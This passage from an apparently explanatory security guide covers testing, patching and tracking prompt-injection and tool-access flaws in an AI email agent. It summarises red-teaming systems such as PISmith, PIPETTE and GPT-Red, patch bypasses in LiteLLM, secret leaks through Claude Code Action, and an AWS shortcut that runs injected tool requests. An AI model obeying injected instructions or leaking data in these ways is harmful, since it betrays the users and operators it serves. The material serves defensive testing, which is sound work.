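Training on PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but in two of those the gap was only one or two tasks. The evidence against PISmith's collection comes mostly from the first row, where the model trained on it also completed six more ordinary tasks. The retraining method made a bigger difference than the choice of attacks. After training on the same PISmith attacks, Qwen3-4B had 19 hijacked tasks with one method and 5 with the other.

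Imitation training's low attack numbers came with a drop in ordinary task completion. Llama-8B completed 39 ordinary tasks before retraining and only 15 or 16 after imitation training on the PISmith or RL-Hammer attacks. An agent that gives up on most of its work is hard to hijack, so a security test also needs to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

PIPETTE is the researchers' own system, and it tries to collect different techniques. After an attack works, a language model writes a short explanation of how it redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One explanation might be that the attack pretends the user's task is finished, and another that it disguises the request as an item on a to-do list. Software reduces thousands of these explanations to a small set of building blocks. It then gives each new attack a score from 0 to 1 for how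 fully the existing blocks explain it, and the attacking model earns

novelty reward = 1 − score, if the attack works, and 0 if it fails.

An attack that only rewords an old trick therefore gets almost no credit, even if it works. To check whether the older tools produced repetitive attacks, He and colleagues measured how well each tool's collection of attacks explained a separate set of published ones. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

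PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and the defence trained on it was the best in every row. A high count therefore doesn't show whether a collection is good or poor. The researchers don't claim that variety alone explains the difference, because the collections also differed in size and sampling. They also haven't compared the scores with human judgement.

In the complete system, the agent also checks before each tool call whether the call serves the user's request. With this check, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 before retraining. In the longer searches, hijacked tasks on GPT-OSS-20B fell from 37 of 40 to 4. Those searches used no instructions about how PIPETTE works, and the MELON result suggests an informed attacker would do better.

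The 40 tasks are deliberately hard. According to Help Net Security, the team chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. They are useful for comparing defences on that model, but not for estimating how often an attack would succeed on an average task. They may be an easier test for the other models, which could be vulnerable on different tasks.

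The shop can group its attacks by hand. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, divides attacks into six classes and 34 techniques according to how the attacker constructs the instruction, and measures coverage by the classes a test includes. If all 21 of the shop's emails belong to two classes, the shop would learn more from writing one email for each of the other four than from adding a hundred similar to those it has.

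### Continuous attack programmes at the laboratories

OpenAI now trains its attackers and its products together. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, works as follows:

1. The system picks a task and one place where an outsider could write, such as a single search result.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on a copy of the defending model, reads what happened and revises it.
3. The system checks that the attack stays within the rules and inserts the final version into a fresh run.
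4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Training then updates both models.

Early versions of the attacker trained against a single defender and often used only a narrow group of tricks, much as PISmith did. Training against many different defenders reduced this. In some practice tasks, the defender browses the web using screenshots, as OpenAI's Atlas browser agent does, and the attacker controls only part of the page, such as an advertisement.

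Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Their results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on which attacks they used. Stored attacks from a human contest all failed. When GPT-Red searched for new attacks in the same scenarios, it succeeded in under 4% of attempts. On attack sets held out from training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. OpenAI had chosen some of those for their strength, and scoring errors made 100% unreachable on some tests. Even so, a customer who saw only the contest result would have a very different impression of the model from one who saw the held-out results.

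GPT-Red supplied attacks for training and also ran the search that tested the result, so the training and the test may miss the same kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

In one trial outside the laboratory's own products, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an agent that ran an office vending machine. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. The successful attack relied on a false claim to be an administrator. The shop should assume that attackers can also practise on a simulation of its agent.

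Google's programme is harder to judge. He et al. cite Google's 2025 account of defending Gemini as an example of pairing automated attacks with retraining. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that the programme for Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but that Google hasn't published its list of techniques or how many of them its tests covered. A customer therefore can't tell whether those tests included anything like finding B.

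If the shop rents a model from such a laboratory, it benefits from this work with each new version. But no laboratory has tested that version with the shop's order tool and mail filter, so the shop still has to run its own three-part test before switching to it.

### What testing can establish for each kind of mitigation

The same clean test result means different things depending on the mitigation:

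| Mitigation | What a clean result supports | What could still defeat it | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the prompt | The model ignored these attacks with this prompt | Another wording, or a new model | Usually small |
| A filter | The filter caught these attacks, or the model ignored them | An attack that reads like normal business mail | Large if the filter discards harmless documents |
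| Retraining | The model resisted these techniques | A technique missing from the training | Anything from a slight gain to a heavy loss |
| A permission rule in code | The tool refuses the forbidden calls tested, whatever the model requests | A missing rule, a coding error or misuse of a permitted action | Blocks any legitimate task that needs the forbidden action |

Filters are difficult to test because a successful attack may contain nothing obviously harmful. Nasr and colleagues found this with many of their attacks. One example reads like a routine note about company policy, and a filter strict enough to catch it would probably discard genuine notes too. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping careless attackers. The shop should test its filter with harmless emails that give instructions, such as a customer asking it to send the invoice to her accountant.

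The model's owner usually does the retraining. The shop can ask its provider how many attack techniques the training covered and how the model performed on ordinary tasks afterwards.

### Permission rules outside the model

A tester can check a permission rule without guessing what an attacker might write. Because the rule examines the tool call, the tester can send it forbidden calls directly, as if an attack had already manipulated the model. A test of the order tool's restriction, for example, can sign in as one customer, request every other customer's orders and require a refusal each time. No wording in an email can change the result, provided that the rule doesn't rely on anything the model can alter.

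Aljumaily and colleagues tested four such rules of increasing strictness. They wrote 33 harmful tool calls, using tricks such as an extra recipient or a web address that resembles a permitted one, and ran each through the rules without a model:

| Rule | Harmful calls let through |
|---|---|
| Allow only listed tools | 27 of 33 |
| Also check the inputs in a simple way | 18 of 33 |
| Check the inputs more carefully | 6 of 33 |
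| Allow only what the user's task needs, and keep confidential data inside | 1 of 33 |

The direct test showed a difference between the two checks that had not appeared in live attacks on a real model, Qwen2.5-7B. In those attacks, the attacker reached the goal in 21% of runs with the simple check and 22% with the careful one. The rates were similar because the attacks didn't disguise their inputs.

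In the same live tests, the attacker succeeded in 8% of runs under the strictest rule and in none under a combination of marked data and a detector. Those results alone are not enough reason to choose the detector, because the attacks were fixed in advance and the study did not run an adaptive search against it. Stock attacks also had a 0% success rate against PIGuard and MELON before an adaptive search defeated both. If its code and policy are sound, the strictest rule limits the attacker to misusing permitted actions. The 8% came from one such case, the false report mentioned earlier. Another would be a phishing link in an email that the agent is allowed to send. Stricter checks on the inputs won't prevent either.

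Gaps in the policy are a more serious risk. In a simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues assumed a model that always obeys the attacker and rated the worst result of each attack from 0 to 10. With a complete set of rules, 23% of attacks still succeeded, but the average harm was 0.69 and none of it was severe. When each rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing, the average rose to 1.62. The test therefore includes a list of everything the agent must never do, and someone who didn't write the rules should check that list.

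The simulation also covered human approval. Without any rule in code, a compromised model could keep sending requests until a tired reviewer approved one, and severe actions went through in every case. Allowing only one approval request per task cut this to 17% of cases. Those figures depend on assumptions about how quickly reviewers tire, which the study did not measure.

The effect on usefulness varies by model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent completed 99% of ordinary tasks with or without the strictest rule. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rule raised completion from 50% to 71%, because it also blocked unauthorised actions that the model took by mistake. The study had only 13 kinds of task, though, and the researchers had written the rules to suit them.

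A more general system, CaMeL, plans its tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a result in which agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their search because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, and they add that such systems suit only a limited range of tasks. The shop's agent is a poor fit because CaMeL would have to plan from the customer's email, which may itself be the attack.

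The restriction on the order tool suits the shop better, but it depends on knowing who sent the email. The tool should take the sender's identity from the mail system, never from the model. The tester then has to test an email with a forged sender and a different reply address. If the mail system accepts both, the order tool will look up the victim's orders and the agent may send them to the attacker, even though every rule works as written.

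## Deploying a fix and finding out when it fails

Most of the tests so far run on a copy of the agent, while customers' emails go to the live one. A tracker with a single "fixed" label can hide the difference, because people use that word for four separate events:

| Event | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes the fix | The changed code meets the closing condition | The version that people can install may not include the change |
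| The maintainers release it | The published package contains the change | Users may still be running an older version |
| The shop installs it | Every running copy of the agent reports the new version | A setting may turn the fix off, or an attack may take a route that avoids it |
| The shop shows that it works | On the live system, the attack fails and a positive control succeeds | An attacker may still hold keys stolen earlier |

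The shop should record a date for each event. Its "verified" state applies to a version of the agent, so finding A can be verified while half the shop's emails still go to a server running the old code.

### Checking the release and the running system

The version number in an advisory is a claim to check, because it can name a release without the fix, as PraisonAI's did.

Installing a new version replaces files on disk, but a program that is already running usually keeps using the old code until someone restarts it. The shop should therefore check the version of each running copy. If the agent runs on two servers and nobody restarts the second, a tester who sends one request has an even chance of reaching the repaired server and seeing the attack fail. So the tester needs a list of the servers and has to test each one directly.

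These tests mustn't expose real data. For finding A, the tester repeats the random-phrase test on each server, using a harmless file, and checks that the article on returns still opens. For finding B, the tester runs the 700 attempts on the copy. The tester can send the live agent a few emails from an invented customer to confirm that its mail filter and order restriction are turned on.

Tests this small can run every day, so they can show when a fix stops working. Rollbacks are a common cause. If the new version breaks refunds, somebody may restore the previous one, which brings back finding A. The shop's deployment software should reopen every finding whose fix is missing from the restored version.

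The shop can also add a fake order containing a random phrase to its live records and raise an alarm if the phrase appears in an outgoing email. Nobody has a legitimate reason to receive that order, so false alarms should be rare. But an attacker who asks for a particular customer's orders wouldn't trigger the alarm.

### Replacing stolen keys

A patch doesn't cancel keys that an attacker has already copied. In the March attack on LiteLLM, the security scanner Trivy, an exploited dependency, had exposed a token for publishing to the package index. The attacker's versions collected credentials as soon as someone installed them, according to PyPI (2026). Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that these versions were online for about 40 minutes, much less than the three hours that Help Net Security reported. Anyone who installed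 one had to replace their keys, even after deleting the package.

Ordinary mistakes leak keys too. In March, LiteLLM's maintainers reported another fault that could make a safety check write users' keys into logs and monitoring records. Fixing the code does not clean the old logs, so someone has to remove any keys they contain and replace those keys.

To replace a key, the shop creates a new one, switches the agent to it and revokes the old one. It should then try the old key and confirm that the provider rejects it, because people sometimes forget to revoke the old key after issuing a new one. The provider's usage records may also show whether a stranger used the old key before it was revoked.

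Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the security company Check Point advises replacing the keys stored in LiteLLM if there is any sign of unauthorised access before the patch. But an intruder who can run commands on a server may be able to delete those signs. The shop has only a few keys, so it should replace all of them whenever outsiders could have exploited such a flaw.

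### Finding copies inside other products

Many platforms and internal tools include LiteLLM, so a company may be running it without having installed it separately. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports that Check Point advises looking for these copies.

The shop's dependency check can't detect a copy inside a supplier's hosted service, and upgrading the shop's own copy doesn't upgrade the supplier's. The check may also miss a copy inside a ready-made server image, which includes its own packages. The shop should search its images and ask each supplier which version it runs.

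### How soon to install a fix

LiteLLM's maintainers fixed a bypass in its MCP features in April. Mascellino reports in *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* that the security company Wiz saw someone exploit it on 7 July, ten weeks after the fix's release and one day before the CVE record appeared. Wiz was watching *honeypots*, decoy servers that researchers use to attract and study attackers. A team that installed routine releases every month would have had the fix by then, but waiting for the CVE record would have been too late.

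LiteLLM's maintainers now plan to distribute fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities privately before publishing them. They argue that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an exploit. Anyone who relies on the public release will therefore get the fix on the same day that attackers can start studying it.

Installing every release immediately is also risky. On 21 October, LiteLLM's release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials. Checking the signature would not have helped, because a signature shows only which pipeline produced a package. The maintainers withdrew the version the same day. A shop that waited a week before each routine update would have avoided both the March and October attacks. It could install a release sooner if the release fixes a weakness that outsiders can reach in its agent, once someone has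 read what changed.

### LiteLLM: a patch that researchers bypassed

LiteLLM can run as a *gateway*, a server that passes a company's requests to model providers and holds the keys for all those providers. Two of its functions let users try out an MCP server before saving it. Until April, anyone with a valid key to the gateway could use these functions to run commands on the machine running it.

*Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes the fix, which limited the two functions to administrators and allowed MCP configurations to start only seven listed programs. The gateway checked the list when a request arrived and again just before starting the program. The second check also covered configurations saved before the fix. The maintainers told users to install version 1.83.7 or later.

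The LiteLLM fix was filed under CVE-2026-30623. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes the same two functions, the same restriction to administrators and the same version under a different CVE number. A tracker that matches findings by CVE number might therefore list one fix twice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave federal agencies until 22 June to address it.

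Researchers at the security company TrendAI then examined the patch for a flaw they had reported and found they could still exploit it. According to the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen, the bypass took less than a second, and the version history showed that AI had helped write the patch. The article links the flaw to CVE-2026-42271, so the patch is probably the April one. The article gives no details of the bypass, and LiteLLM has not replied to TrendAI in any security post on its blog since April, so TrendAI is the only source for the claim.

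TrendAI also looked at 4,459 LiteLLM installations that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 65% of them, about 2,900, ran a version older than the patch. The other 1,560 or so had the patch but, if TrendAI is right, were still not fully protected. An attacker couldn't necessarily get into every installation running an old version, and companies that keep LiteLLM off the public internet may update it at a different rate.

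Querying each running gateway for its version would have identified the first group. Identifying the second group required a variant test on the patch. The tester would start from the rule that gateway users must not be able to run commands of their own choosing, then check whether they could still break that rule using the permitted programs.

AI-written patches for difficult flaws are often incomplete. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six severe and complicated vulnerabilities. Many of the patches had the same faults as those in PATCHBENCH, such as a narrow check that left the cause in place. Underhill (2026) reports in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that more than half of the cases ended without a full fix. The models would probably do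 better on simpler flaws.

In April, the maintainers wrote that nobody could exploit the LiteLLM flaw without a valid key. The security company Horizon3.ai later found that attackers could bypass this requirement through a flaw in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses. The maintainers say the bypass works only under three conditions. Still, teams that had postponed the upgrade because of the key requirement needed to reconsider.

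Other fixes arrived in different releases. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of flaws, reported in February, that could turn an ordinary user into an administrator and lead to control of the server. The full set of fixes came on 25 April. These are the versions that each source recommends:

| Weakness | Version said to contain the fix |
|---|---|
| Running commands through the MCP test functions | 1.83.7, though TrendAI says the patch is incomplete |
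| Reaching administrative functions, and redirecting requests that carry providers' keys | 1.83.9, according to Check Point |
| Obsidian's chain from ordinary user to control of the server | 1.83.14 |
| Bypassing the login through Starlette | 1.84.0, with more hardening in 1.84.3 |

A company that installed 1.83.7 after CISA's warning and closed its ticket would have lacked some of these fixes. The sources also don't fully agree. The maintainers list 1.83.0 as the fix for the administrative flaw, and Help Net Security reports that 1.83.7 already included a newer Starlette. A company could settle both questions for its own gateway by testing it while it runs.

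Even the newest version may not stay secure for long. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes four attacks on four LiteLLM versions, each starting from a restricted user account and ending in control of the server. Whenever the maintainers patched one, the researchers looked for another way in.

### Claude Code Action: another route after each patch

Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on a GitHub project. The agent may read a bug report from a stranger in a workflow that also has access to secret keys. Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, exploited this combination to extract secrets from Anthropic's own project in its default configuration.

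Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes several rounds in which Meged reported a finding and Anthropic patched it and paid him a bounty. He says that "each patch closed the specific hole", but each one also showed him where the new boundary was and therefore where to look for a gap. In the last round he recovered secrets through a channel that had survived all the earlier fixes. It involved no connection to an attacker's server, no writes and no logs.

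Meged attributes the leaks to the way the workflow combined separate decisions. One part of the harness approved a command because it looked harmless, and a later part published the output by default, without checking whether it was safe to publish. A patch to the first part could block that command, but the workflow would still publish the output of other approved commands without checking it.

Every patch would have passed a test that replayed the reported attack. A better test would be to put a fake secret in a copy of the workflow, submit hostile bug reports and search for the secret in everything an outsider can read. The agent might disclose the secret in an altered form that the search could miss, so the team also needs the audit that Meged recommends, which involves following each output to the next component that uses it and checking whether the original approval still makes sense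 there. In the shop, for example, it may be safe for the agent to read an order but unsafe to include it in a reply to a stranger.

Meged thinks that paying for each bypass separately can make a problem look closed when its cause remains. He contrasts this with Google, which described its fix for a related problem as an update to its trust model. His employer sells automated security testing, and the article includes no response from Anthropic and no count of the rounds. The repeated bounties suggest that Anthropic accepted the individual findings as real.

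### AWS and Strands: a managed service and the code beneath it

In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's managed service for running agents, a logged-in user could place a ready-made tool request at the end of a conversation. The service could then run that tool without calling the model, so the system prompt and any training against prompt injection had no effect.

AWS changed the service to reject tool requests supplied by callers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw affected the service before 31 July and that customers didn't have to do anything, because AWS runs the service and installed the fix itself.

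The researchers who found the flaw, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, say that AgentCore's harness uses Strands, AWS's open-source framework for building agents. Strands had a comparable path that ran a tool without calling the model if the latest message in a conversation included a tool request. In April someone proposed removing this path, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. The path was still in the main version of the code on 5 August.

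AWS told the researchers that customers were responsible for this behaviour. In a new page of the Strands documentation, it told developers to build the message history from their own application, not from input that a caller can influence.

Whether the shortcut is dangerous depends on who can write to that history. If the shop had built its email agent with Strands, its harness would add each email to the conversation as ordinary text. If a customer typed something that looked like a tool request, Strands would still pass it to the model as text. The shortcut would therefore not be a problem for the shop, although Finding B still would be.

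Now suppose the shop adds a chat page where the customer's browser stores the conversation and sends all of it back with each question. A customer could insert a real tool request into the returned history, and the agent would run it without first running the model. The restriction on the order tool would still work if it took the customer's identity from the login, but a restriction written only in the system prompt would fail because only the model reads that prompt.

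The two agents could use the same version of Strands, so a dependency check can't distinguish them. The check would also have had nothing to match, because AWS had published no separate CVE record or patch notice for Strands.

AWS's position is reasonable for applications that keep control of their own history, but a developer who read only that AgentCore was fixed might assume that Strands was too. A team that uses Strands should inspect its installed version, since the code may have changed after August. The team should then request a harmless test tool, which only writes a marker, through every entry point that customers can use. The test passes if the marker does not appear and the application still answers an ordinary question.

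### Reopening a finding

When a new report casts doubt on an old fix, the shop can follow these steps:

1. **Limit the harm.** The owner switches off the affected tool or route and replaces any keys that an attacker may have copied. Someone saves the logs before restarting anything.
2. **Link the new finding to the old one.** If the old closing condition no longer holds, the old finding reopens. A different route gets its own entry with a link, so that a series like Meged's appears as one recurring problem.
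3. **Identify the event that failed.** A faulty patch needs more programming, but a fix that never reached one server needs a change to the installation process.
4. **Search for the shared cause.** The team writes the cause in one sentence and looks for other places where it applies.
5. **Review other findings closed on the same evidence.** Each becomes inconclusive until someone repeats its test by a method that avoids the error.
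6. **Rewrite the closing condition.** It should cover the cause, and someone who didn't write the fix should test it.

The AWS case shows why the fourth step needs a description of the cause. Ingber and Ivgi found related flaws in agent software from Google and Vercel, a web-hosting company. The attacks required different kinds of access, but in each case the software accepted data formatted like a model's tool request, or like an approval of one, without checking where it came from. Google fixed two such flaws in one release of its Agent Development Kit, but the CVE record for that release covers only one of them, so a team that searched by CVE number would have missed the other.

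For the fifth step, the shop has to record why it closed each finding. If it had dismissed several LiteLLM flaws because an attacker needed a valid key, the Starlette bypass would be a reason to review all of them.

If the same cause reopens a finding a second time, the shop should change the design instead of blocking another route. Meged recommends checking whether an action is safe both when the harness first approves it and when its result is used. For example, the shop could check every email for other customers' orders immediately before sending it, whichever tool supplied the text.

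Suppose findings A and B have both been verified, and the shop adds a third server for the Christmas rush. A programmer creates it from an old disk image and forgets to add it to the list of servers. Two days later, the phrase from the invented order appears in an email to a stranger. The owner disconnects the server and reopens finding B, because the old image lacks the restriction on the order tool.

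The fix was sound, so the installation had failed. The shop had relied on a handwritten list to show that every server was up to date. It had used the same list for finding A and every other fix since the date of the image, so all those findings become inconclusive. The shop gets a new list from its hosting company, tests every server on it, and searches two days of outgoing mail for real customers' orders.

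## Reporting progress over time

A few months into this work, the shop's tracker holds a dozen findings, and the owner wants to know whether the agent is getting safer. The owner can't tell from the number of open findings, because it falls when programmers repair the agent but also when somebody switches off a test.

### Measures worth reporting

The shop can report six measures. In these formulas, N is the number of findings on record, leaving out false reports and duplicates.

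| Measure | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Open findings by severity and age | Unresolved findings at each severity, grouped by days since the first report | Lowering a finding's severity makes the serious group look smaller |
| Share verified closed | Findings now verified ÷ N | It falls when a thorough scan finds more weaknesses, and rises if someone records one easy flaw as several |
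| Time to verified closure | Days until half of all findings are verified closed | It looks short if the calculation leaves out open findings |
| Share reopened | Findings reopened after verification ÷ findings ever verified | It stays at zero if nobody retests |
| Share inconclusive | Findings now inconclusive ÷ N | It looks low if the team counts failed tests as passes |
| Scan coverage | Required tests that finished with a working positive control ÷ required tests | Dropping a tool from the inventory removes its tests from the total |

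Accepted risks belong among the unresolved findings, on a separate line. Otherwise the owner could make the report look better by accepting every risk. A reopened finding keeps the date of its first report, because a weakness that has come back three times in a year isn't new.

The share of findings verified closed is easier to interpret when the findings are of similar age. The shop could take all findings first reported at least 90 days ago and give the share it verified closed within 90 days of the first report. This figure would leave out new findings from last week's scan, which nobody has had time to fix.

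With so few findings, the report should always give counts beside percentages. One reopened finding out of seven is 14%, which readers could mistake for a trend if they saw only the percentage.

### Why the average repair time is too low

Suppose a tracker holds five findings. Three closed after 10, 20 and 40 days, and the other two are still open after 30 and 60 days. The average for the closed findings is

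(10 + 20 + 40) / 3 = 23.3 days.

This average leaves out the two open findings, which may be the hardest to repair. It also gives the team a reason not to fix them, because closing the older one today would raise the average to 32.5 days and make the fix look like a setback. Counting both as closed today gives an average of 32 days, which is still too low because neither has closed.

The *Kaplan–Meier method* estimates the share of findings still open at each age. It uses an open finding for as long as the team has observed it and then drops it from the calculation. Whenever a finding closes, the method multiplies the running share by

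1 − (findings that close at that age / findings still under observation just before).

| Age in days | What happens | Under observation just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One finding closes | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 | One finding closes | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 30 | Observation of an open finding ends | 3 | 60% |
| 40 | One finding closes | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 60 | Observation of an open finding ends | 1 | 30% |

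The median is the first age at which the share still open is 50% or less, which is 40 days here. Part of the gap between 23.3 and 40 days arises because the first figure is an average and the second is a median. The median of the three closed findings alone is 20 days, so leaving out the open findings halves the median in this example.

The method assumes that a finding that is no longer observed is as likely to close later as others of the same age. That is reasonable when observation ends only because the reporting date is reached. It would be wrong for accepted risks, since owners tend to accept the weaknesses that are hard to repair. The shop should therefore count an accepted risk as open up to the reporting date.

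Five findings is also a very small sample. If the one that closed on day 40 had stayed open, the estimated share would never have dropped below 60%, and there would be no median. The report should then give the result as "median not reached", because a blank might look like missing data.

### How long MCP servers take to repair

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 35 came from the National Vulnerability Database, a public US government catalogue, and 18 came from problem reports on GitHub. Command injection accounted for 27 of the 53, and another nine let a program reach files outside its folder, as finding A does.

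Maintainers took an average of 37.3 days to fix the vulnerabilities they patched. Those still unpatched had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. The study classed 33 of the 53 cases (62.3%) as "high-priority mitigation".

The 37-day average covers only patched cases, so it isn't a typical repair time overall. The 92-day average is how long the unpatched cases had gone without a fix when the researchers stopped, so it isn't a repair time. If the researchers had stopped 30 days later and nobody had fixed anything in between, it would have been 122.3 days.

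The study's categories add up to 41 fixed vulnerabilities and 12 unpatched ones, which allows a rough correction:

(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 41 = 64 days of exposure for each fix.

This would be the average repair time if every open vulnerability had the same chance of being fixed each day. Maintainers probably repair the easy ones first, in which case the true average is longer. A Kaplan–Meier estimate needs the time for each case, but the paper gives only averages.

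The "high-priority" figure does set an upper limit on the median. Shi and colleagues took their categories from *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, by Shen, Dai and colleagues. In that paper, "high priority" means only that developers mitigated the vulnerability within 60 days, regardless of how important anyone thought it was. If Shi and colleagues used the same threshold, maintainers fixed at least 62% of the vulnerabilities within 60 days, so the median was 60 days or less.

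"Fixed" here means that a maintainer changed the code. Four of the 41 repairs (9.8%) left the vulnerability exploitable, so 37 of the 53 cases (70%) had a working fix. The time to fix runs from the first public report to the code change, so it excludes any time the maintainers spent on a private report beforehand and the time users took to install the new version.

The sample consists of publicly reported flaws in open-source projects, so it can't be used to predict how quickly the shop's courier would repair a private server. The researchers also propose a defence that rewrites tool descriptions without changing the server's code, and slow repairs strengthen their argument for it. They report that the average fix changed 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files, though a few very large changes could account for much of that.

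The study by Shen, Dai and colleagues is larger, with 221 vulnerabilities in 50 agent applications. Developers had mitigated 159 of them, in 30.3 days on average. The median was 11 days, and a few slow cases, including one of 209 days, pulled up the average. Including the 62 unmitigated vulnerabilities moves the median to somewhere between 11 and 50 days. The published quartiles don't allow a closer estimate.

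Their definition of mitigation is generous and includes printing a security warning or moving risky code into a package labelled experimental. The researchers checked the 159 mitigations and judged 43 still exploitable and another 12 exploitable if users chose unsafe settings. Developers had mitigated 72% of the vulnerabilities, but only 52% effectively, even counting those 12 as successes. The "no response" group also includes reports that developers disputed, some of which may have been disputed with good reason.

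### Separating a change in the agent from a change in the scanner

Suppose the shop's static scanner gave 20 warnings in August and 12 in September. Programmers had changed the agent in between, but the shop had also installed a new version of the scanner. To find out which change mattered, it runs both versions of the scanner on both versions of the agent:

| | August agent | September agent | Effect of changing the agent |
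|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 20 warnings | 18 warnings | −2 |
| New scanner | 13 warnings | 12 warnings | −1 |
| Effect of changing the scanner | −7 | −6 | |

The shop would normally compare the 20 warnings at the top left with the 12 at the bottom right. The scanner stays the same along each row, and the agent stays the same down each column. The change in the agent explains only one or two of the eight warnings that disappeared. The exact number depends on which change comes first in the calculation, so the shop should report the range.

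If two flaws are repaired and two new ones appear, the total stays the same, so the shop should also match individual warnings between scans. In this example, no new warnings had appeared, but the new scanner no longer reported seven of the warnings on the August agent. Someone read the code behind each of the seven and found that six were false alarms. The seventh was a real flaw, still present in the September agent, whose error messages reveal the names of the shop's folders. That finding stays open, and the shop needs another test for it because the new scanner misses it.

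If the shop updates the scanner on a day when the agent doesn't change, it only needs to rescan the agent once with the new version and attribute any difference in the results to the scanner.

In a dependency check, the database of advisories counts as part of the scanner, so reproducing an old result requires a copy of the database from that day. Scanners that rely on a supplier's service, such as Agent Scan, pose a similar problem. The shop can keep the spare copy of its code that contains finding A, add a few other known flaws and scan it every month. If the scanner stops reporting one of those flaws, the scanner has changed.

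The same table works for live tests, with the old and new sets of attacks in place of the two scanners. Each cell holds an attack success rate, and the shop should ignore differences that could be due to chance. Four runs of the 300-attempt test would cost about $60 in model fees.

### How often organisations resolve findings in AI systems

The two academic studies measured how maintainers repair public software. Most figures on how companies fix their own AI systems come from firms that sell security testing.

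Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses data from more than 16,500 penetration tests over five years. Organisations resolved 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI and language model applications, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. Across all tests, the typical organisation resolved 86% of its high-risk findings. The data came from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests and gains if companies worry about AI flaws.

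The gap between 38% and 86% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 86% is the fix rate for a typical organisation, while the 38% appears to be the rate across all high-risk AI findings, so a few companies with many unresolved flaws could lower it. AI findings may also be newer on average, giving companies less time to fix them. The year before, Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* put the fix rate for serious findings of every kind at 69%, apparently as a share of all such findings. The 21% for generative AI flaws was still far below that.

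Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), a marketing publication, claims that two serious AI vulnerabilities remain open for each one fixed. That is slightly worse than a resolution rate of 38%, which means about 1.6 open for each one fixed.

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) covers software in general. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organisations fully remediated only 26% of critical vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. Critical vulnerabilities here are those in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CyberScoop gives the sample as more than 13,000 organisations.

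By this comparison, AI findings do better than ordinary software, with 38% resolved against 26%. By Cobalt's, they do much worse. The sources are counting different events:

| Source | What had to happen | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | A maintainer changed an MCP server's code to fix a public flaw | 77% | 37.3 days on average, fixed cases only |
| Shen, Dai and colleagues | Developers of an agent application took some mitigating step | 72% | Median 11 days, mitigated cases only |
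| Cyentia Institute | A company resolved a high-risk finding from an AI penetration test | 38% | Not comparable |
| Verizon | An organisation fully remediated a flaw that attackers were exploiting | 26% | Median 43 days |

The first two rows cover writing a fix, and the last mostly covers installing fixes that other people wrote. A company that depends on an open-source agent framework has to wait for both. The shop can't use any of these figures to judge whether its record is good, so it should mainly compare itself with its own earlier results.

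The median repair time can stay the same while a backlog grows, so a manager who sees only the median can miss the change. The security company Qualys, which supplied some of Verizon's data, found this pattern in its analysis. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, while the share of vulnerability instances still open 28 days after CISA listed them rose from 27% to 35%.

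The two figures are measured from different events, which may explain part of the difference. Abbasi attributes the backlog to volume, since the number of instances rose by 78% in a year while teams closed more of them than ever. He concludes that companies need automated remediation, which Qualys sells. His figure of nine days is also much shorter than Verizon's 43, probably because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon waits until an organisation has dealt with all of them.

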